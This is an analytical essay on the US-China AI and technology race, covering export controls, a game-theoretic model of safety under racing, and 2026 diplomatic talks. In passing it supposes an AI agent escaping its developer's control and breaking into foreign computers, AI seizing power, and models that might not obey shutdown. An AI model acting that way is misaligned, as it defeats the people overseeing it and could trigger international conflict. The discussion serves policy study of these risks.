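Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser when the framework came out, has since reconsidered what the United States is competing for. In *The Tech High Ground*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Sullivan (2026) writes that American policy long rested on the assumption that China was running the same race a few steps behind, and that the American lead would last or even sustain itself. "That assumption has not been borne out," he concludes. In 2022 he wanted the largest possible lead in certain technologies. He now thinks it is misleading to picture the contest as a race to the next invention, because the contest has no finish line.

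In Sullivan's account, China bets on production, scale and control of the inputs other countries need. It accepts enormous waste, subsidising many companies so that a few survive to dominate the world market. Batteries are his main example. China first captured the supply chain, then used its manufacturing experience to move ahead in battery design, and now makes more than 70% of the world's lithium-ion batteries. The United States had assumed it could keep research at home while factories moved abroad. He argues that engineering know-how left with the factories, so the country that makes a product eventually becomes better at improving it.

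Sullivan also cites Ding in support of spreading inventions through the economy and the armed forces, which he thinks the Soviet Union failed to do. But he gives production a larger role than Ding's theory requires. In Ding's account, a country can grow rich by using machines it neither invented nor made. Sullivan fears that such a country can be cut off from supplies, as China showed when it restricted exports of rare earths.

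The CSIS study *Tech Edge*, published four months before Sullivan's essay, makes a similar point about production but divides technologies by the kind of industrial base they need.

| Type | Examples | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| Stack | AI chips and models | The United States, with 90% of the market for AI accelerators and 40 notable models to China's 15 |
| Precision | Jet engines | The United States; China still has no certified commercial jet engine in flight |
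| Production | Machine tools | The European Union and Japan at the high end |
| Base | Rare earths, steel | China, with 90% of rare-earth processing and over half of the world's steel |

Sullivan wants the United States to be first to invent, first to deploy and secure in its supplies, all "at once". The categories in *Tech Edge* help show where restriction or openness could work. Jet engines fit Gilli and Gilli's argument, since decades of accumulated skill protect them better than any licence. AI chips and models gain value as more people build on them, which is a reason to sell them widely. In machine tools, an American ban would achieve little unless Europe and Japan joined it. Their strength comes from dense supplier networks and continuous vocational training. The United States has no lead to protect in rare earths, where China is the country that can ration supply.

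AI is hard to place in one category because its software spreads like other stack technologies, while its chips depend on precision machines and on minerals that China refines. The study also counts notable models and measures market share, which give little indication of how widely companies and armed forces use AI. Breadth of use would be the better measure under Ding's theory.

Although Sullivan now criticises the race metaphor, he still wants strict controls on chip sales to China, and calls relaxing them "voluntarily surrendering" a decisive advantage. Like Girishankar and Borman, he replies to critics that China's drive for self-reliance began before the controls. In other countries, he wants the government to help American companies sell cloud services, chips and technical standards, with loans and technical assistance where China offers subsidised packages. This is close to Trump's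 export programme, but Sullivan would add stronger safety standards and protections for privacy and human rights. He also accuses the administration of alienating the allies it needs.

Sullivan still describes Biden's chip policy as a "small yard" with a "high fence". That description is hard to reconcile with the Diffusion Framework, which required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere in the world, and he does not mention the framework in the essay. He therefore leaves open how many chips a country such as India or Brazil should be able to buy, and what it should have to promise in return.

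## Does a larger lead make an AI race safer?

Sullivan describes a contest with no finish line, but many people who work on AI safety think the first system that outperforms people at nearly everything may be a finish line for AI. That system might give its owner a lasting advantage, or cause a disaster for everyone if its developers lost control of it. This gives them another reason to value a lead, because a developer that is far ahead has time to stop and test its systems, while one that is a few weeks ahead may feel it does not.

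### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this idea into a simple model. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

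Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with no enmity does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capability and that the leader's is greater by *L*. Once the leader has chosen its safety level *s*, the follower can do one of two things:

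- It can let the leader win. This is worth *s*(1 − *e*), the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by what that outcome is worth to the follower.
- It can undercut the leader by reducing its own safety to just below *s* − *L*. It then wins, and its AI works with a probability of almost *s* − *L*, so this option is worth almost *s* − *L*.

The follower gains by undercutting if *s* − *L* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *L*/*e*. The most safety the leader can afford is therefore

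*s* = *L*/*e*

or complete safety if *L* is at least as large as *e*. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result without the algebra.

With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.4 without being undercut. If it chose 0.6, the follower would get a payoff of 0.3 by letting it win and nearly 0.4 by undercutting it, so the follower would undercut. The table shows the leader's maximum safety level for other values of enmity and lead.

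| Lead | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |

Doubling the lead doubles the level of safety the leader can maintain, up to the maximum of 1. Halving the enmity has the same effect, which is the formal case for engagement. The enmity that matters is the follower's, so the result depends on how bad an American victory would look to Beijing.

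The formula gives an upper limit on safety, and the leader may end up below it. If both teams choose at the same time, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.3 and the follower 0.1. Neither would then gain by changing its choice alone, provided the leader wins ties. A leader that can publicly commit to a safety level is more likely to reach the limit than one that has to guess how reckless its rival will be.

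In the model, the leader could also take twice as many precautions with the same lead if each one slowed development half as much. Better testing methods could therefore improve safety as much as a longer lead, even if the rival had them too.

Nobody knows how many months of real progress correspond to a lead of 0.2, so the model cannot show whether an eight-month lead is enough. It also assumes that the teams agree on how dangerous the technology is and that only the first AI matters. It is mainly useful for showing which changes make a race safer or more dangerous.

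### What rivals know and what they share

Knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give the following chances of disaster for two teams whose capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1.

| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' | 67% | 42% |

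A team that does not know it is behind has less reason to gamble. But at an enmity of 0.5, teams are safer when they know both teams' capabilities than when they know only their own, because a leader that knows it is well ahead can take more precautions. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

The United States and China can no longer choose not to know how close they are in AI, since anyone can test a published AI model and government testers estimate the gap in months. But they can still misjudge that gap. In the model of the race, an American developer that thinks China is closer than it is will take fewer precautions than its lead allows. One that thinks China is further behind than it is may take so many precautions that China gains by taking fewer. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager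 study how such uncertainty affects the risks states take.

The size of a lead also depends on what the leader publishes. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped develop the race model, distinguished openness about source code and science from openness about safety techniques and goals. He expected more openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term, but his main concern was that it "could exacerbate a racing dynamic". If everyone has nearly the same code and ideas when advanced AI arrives, a developer that slows down to take precautions may lose the race. Openness about safety techniques does not have this drawback, because it makes precautions easier for everyone to take.

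Bostrom's concern applies to open-weight models because a release that gives China little it could not already match may still bring more developers close to the frontier. In the race model, when enmity is 0.5 and every team knows the others' capabilities, increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67%.

The race model can also support sharing technology. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could reduce enmity by sharing technologies, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. But sharing technology also shrinks the lead, so it makes the race safer only if enmity falls by a larger proportion than the lead does.

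### Slowing down while a rival does not

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the best-known argument for using a lead to buy time. He doubts that China could be persuaded to stop, so he would deny it chips and use the time gained to develop AI more carefully. In a January 2026 essay, he warned that AI could seize power, help autocracies repress people or help individuals build biological weapons. According to Semafor, he wanted democracies to outpace autocracies while moving carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, and saw chip controls on China as one of the measures needed.

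On this argument, the United States can slow down for safety only if China is held back too. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead and Chinese progress continues at its present speed. The Americans could then stop for eight months, or work at half speed for sixteen, before China caught up.

They might have longer than that, because a follower that relies on copying slows down as it runs out of things to copy. The earlier catch-up example shows how much difference this could make, and how much that depends on the side effects of restriction.

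| Case in the catch-up example | Lead | How long the leader could stop before being caught |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 3.3 years | 5.5 years |
| Restriction cuts spillovers only | 4.4 years | 7.3 years |
| Restriction also slows the leader and spurs the follower | 3.1 years | 4.1 years |

Restriction lengthens the lead by almost two years if it only reduces spillovers, but shortens it by more than a year if it also has the side effects that critics fear. Amodei's argument therefore depends on the same disputed evidence about self-reliance and lost research as the rest of the case for controls.

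Anthropic also has a commercial stake. Its models compete with cheap Chinese ones, and it buys large amounts of compute. When the US government keeps chips from China, Anthropic loses no sales and may find chips easier to get. Nvidia has the opposite interest because it sells the chips. An agreed slowdown could also help whichever companies were ahead when it began.

A more basic difficulty is that a leading American developer's closest competitor is usually another American developer. In the race model, the lead is the distance between first and second place, so an eight-month lead over China does not help a company whose nearest American rival is a few weeks behind. Holding China back would make a slowdown less risky for the United States, but the government or the companies would still have to arrange one. Amodei partly addresses this by supporting domestic regulation as well as export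 controls.

### When AI speeds up AI research

Recursive self-improvement could make a small lead much more valuable. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei wrote that AI models could barely program four years earlier but now did most of the programming at the big AI companies. If AI also took over the rest of the research, such as choosing experiments and interpreting the results, each generation of models would help build the next one faster.

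The catch-up model can include this effect. Suppose that each country's own growth rises by *k* for every unit its technology level rises, measured in logarithms as before. The change in the gap each year then becomes

(*a* − *b*) + (*k* − *s*)*G*

where *s* is again the share of the gap that spillovers close each year, as in the original catch-up model. The gap settles only if *k* is smaller than *s*. With the same illustrative growth rates as before, it settles at these levels:

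| Self-improvement, *k* | Without restriction (*s* = 0.20) | With restriction (*s* = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.33 |
| 0.10 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.18 | 10 | Grows without limit |

With moderate self-improvement, the restriction doubles the gap, and with strong self-improvement it stops the follower from ever keeping pace. Chips also matter more when AI can improve itself, because a country with more compute can run more AI systems that do research. This is why people who expect rapid self-improvement care so much about enforcing chip controls in the next year or two.

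People disagree about how strong the effect will be. Writing code is only part of research, and large experiments take time and compute no matter how clever the researcher is. If AI did half of the work instantly and the other half took as long as before, research would go only twice as fast. New ideas may also become harder to find as the easy ones run out, which would lower *k*. Those who expect a strong effect can reply that AI will learn to do the remaining work and design experiments that need less compute.

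The leader also might not keep the benefit to itself. A follower can use an open-weight model for its own research, or distil a closed one, so better AI at the frontier could also increase spillovers. The leader could prevent some of this by keeping its best research models internal, but then it could not earn money by selling them.

Even strong self-improvement might leave less time for safety. If research went four times as fast and the gap in capability stayed the same, an eight-month lead would shrink to two months. The leader could pause for three months of testing today and stay ahead, but the same pause would then lose the lead. The capability gap would have to grow fourfold to keep the lead at eight months. Recursive self-improvement therefore gives more reason to want a large lead than to expect that the lead will provide time for safety work.

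### How a larger lead could backfire

A leader may use its lead to go faster. In the race model, the leader takes precautions because it knows the danger and wants to avoid it. A company that thinks the danger is small has no such reason, and investors may want new products sooner. The Trump administration has sought dominance in AI without proposing to use it to slow down. Controls that extended the US lead by three months would make AI safer only if somebody used those months for testing, security or research on how to control AI systems.

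Some theorists doubt that even an enormous danger would restrain the competitors. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which waiting is normally wise when mistakes are serious, but the fear of coming second removes most of the value of waiting. The players then race as if the danger did not exist, however large the shared disaster would be. A long lead might make the leader more willing to wait, but only if it felt sure of keeping that lead.

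Restriction may also increase enmity. If export controls raise the American lead in the race model from 0.2 to 0.3 but raise China's enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the level of safety the leader can maintain falls from 0.4 to 0.375. A restriction makes the race safer only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity.

Nobody can measure enmity well enough to apply this test, but there are signs of distrust. Before the leaders' summit in September 2026, Chinese state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest in AI talks to fear that China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). They also expected more restrictions, which they thought would push Chinese companies towards self-reliance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when one country races to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people across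 most tasks, its opponents become more likely to race too. Supporters of controls can answer that Beijing would distrust Washington and pursue advanced AI even without them, in which case restrictions would increase the lead while adding little to the enmity.

A race is most dangerous when a rival expects to lose for good. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) is self-defeating. If the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, which is the usual reason for racing, its rivals have a strong reason to prevent that, by force if necessary. They also warn that a race makes developers more likely to lose control of the AI, and that the concentration of power could undermine democracy in the winning country. They think each of the two governments would prefer joint restraint if it could be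 sure that the other was complying.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, argues that a lead in AI invites attack if it looks about to become permanent. The paper predicts that rivals would sabotage a state making an aggressive bid for AI dominance, starting with spying and cyberattacks and possibly ending with strikes on data centres. It calls the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Schmidt had chaired the commission that wanted a two-generation lead in chips in 2021, and all three still want the United States to compete.

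The analogy with nuclear weapons has weaknesses that make deterrence less reliable, though they don't make sabotage less likely. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but progress in AI can come from a new algorithm that satellites can't detect. A government might attack too early because it misread ordinary progress, or too late because it didn't see the decisive work. Damaging a few data centres might also delay a rival by only months.

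The race model leaves out sabotage, so the follower can compete only by cutting its own safety level. The model also caps enmity at 1, although Armstrong and colleagues mention that some teams might hate each other enough to prefer a disaster to a rival's win. Such a follower would cut safety whenever doing so let it overtake the leader, so the leader could stay ahead only by keeping its safety level no higher than its lead. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster would be at least 80%.

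A rival that expects to lose might ask for a deal instead. A country far behind has little chance of winning and still shares the danger, so it could gain a lot from a mutual slowdown. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. A lead would then give the United States bargaining power, but only if it was willing to accept limits on its own companies and both sides could check compliance.

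### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments were already talking about AI under Biden. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, much as the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had proposed. They did not agree on how to verify this.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to start new talks, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Officials held the first session in September during a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Including AI in trade negotiations gives the two governments a regular occasion to discuss it, but the next tariff dispute could also disrupt the talks.

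After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). The White House said the two sides would call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese government still used the term "AI" in its version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

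If an American AI agent escaped its developer's control and broke into Chinese computers, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government. A prompt warning through the incident channel could stop China from retaliating, provided Beijing believed it. But Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. By 17 November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

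In a speech on 10 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", as quoted in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The plan contained no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). It therefore fell well short of the "cooperative mutual restraint" that the White House had endorsed for some technologies in August.

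In the race model, exchanging test methods is still useful because it can reduce the effort that safety requires without narrowing the lead. It carries some risk, since a test that detects a dangerous ability can also show a rival how to produce it. The two sides could begin with methods that reveal little, such as tests of whether a model obeys an instruction to shut down.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US government filed its rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. They spoke for about an hour and were very friendly in public, but did not settle their disputes over AI chips (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global regulation (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump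 Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on minimum guardrails, but that is hard to reconcile with Trump's remarks and needs better confirmation.

Xi's position requires China to give up little, because a country that is behind gains from any rule that slows the country ahead. Washington therefore has reason to ask what limits Beijing would accept on its own developers. Trump's position has a similar problem, because China has no reason to accept limits if the US government wants none on itself. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.
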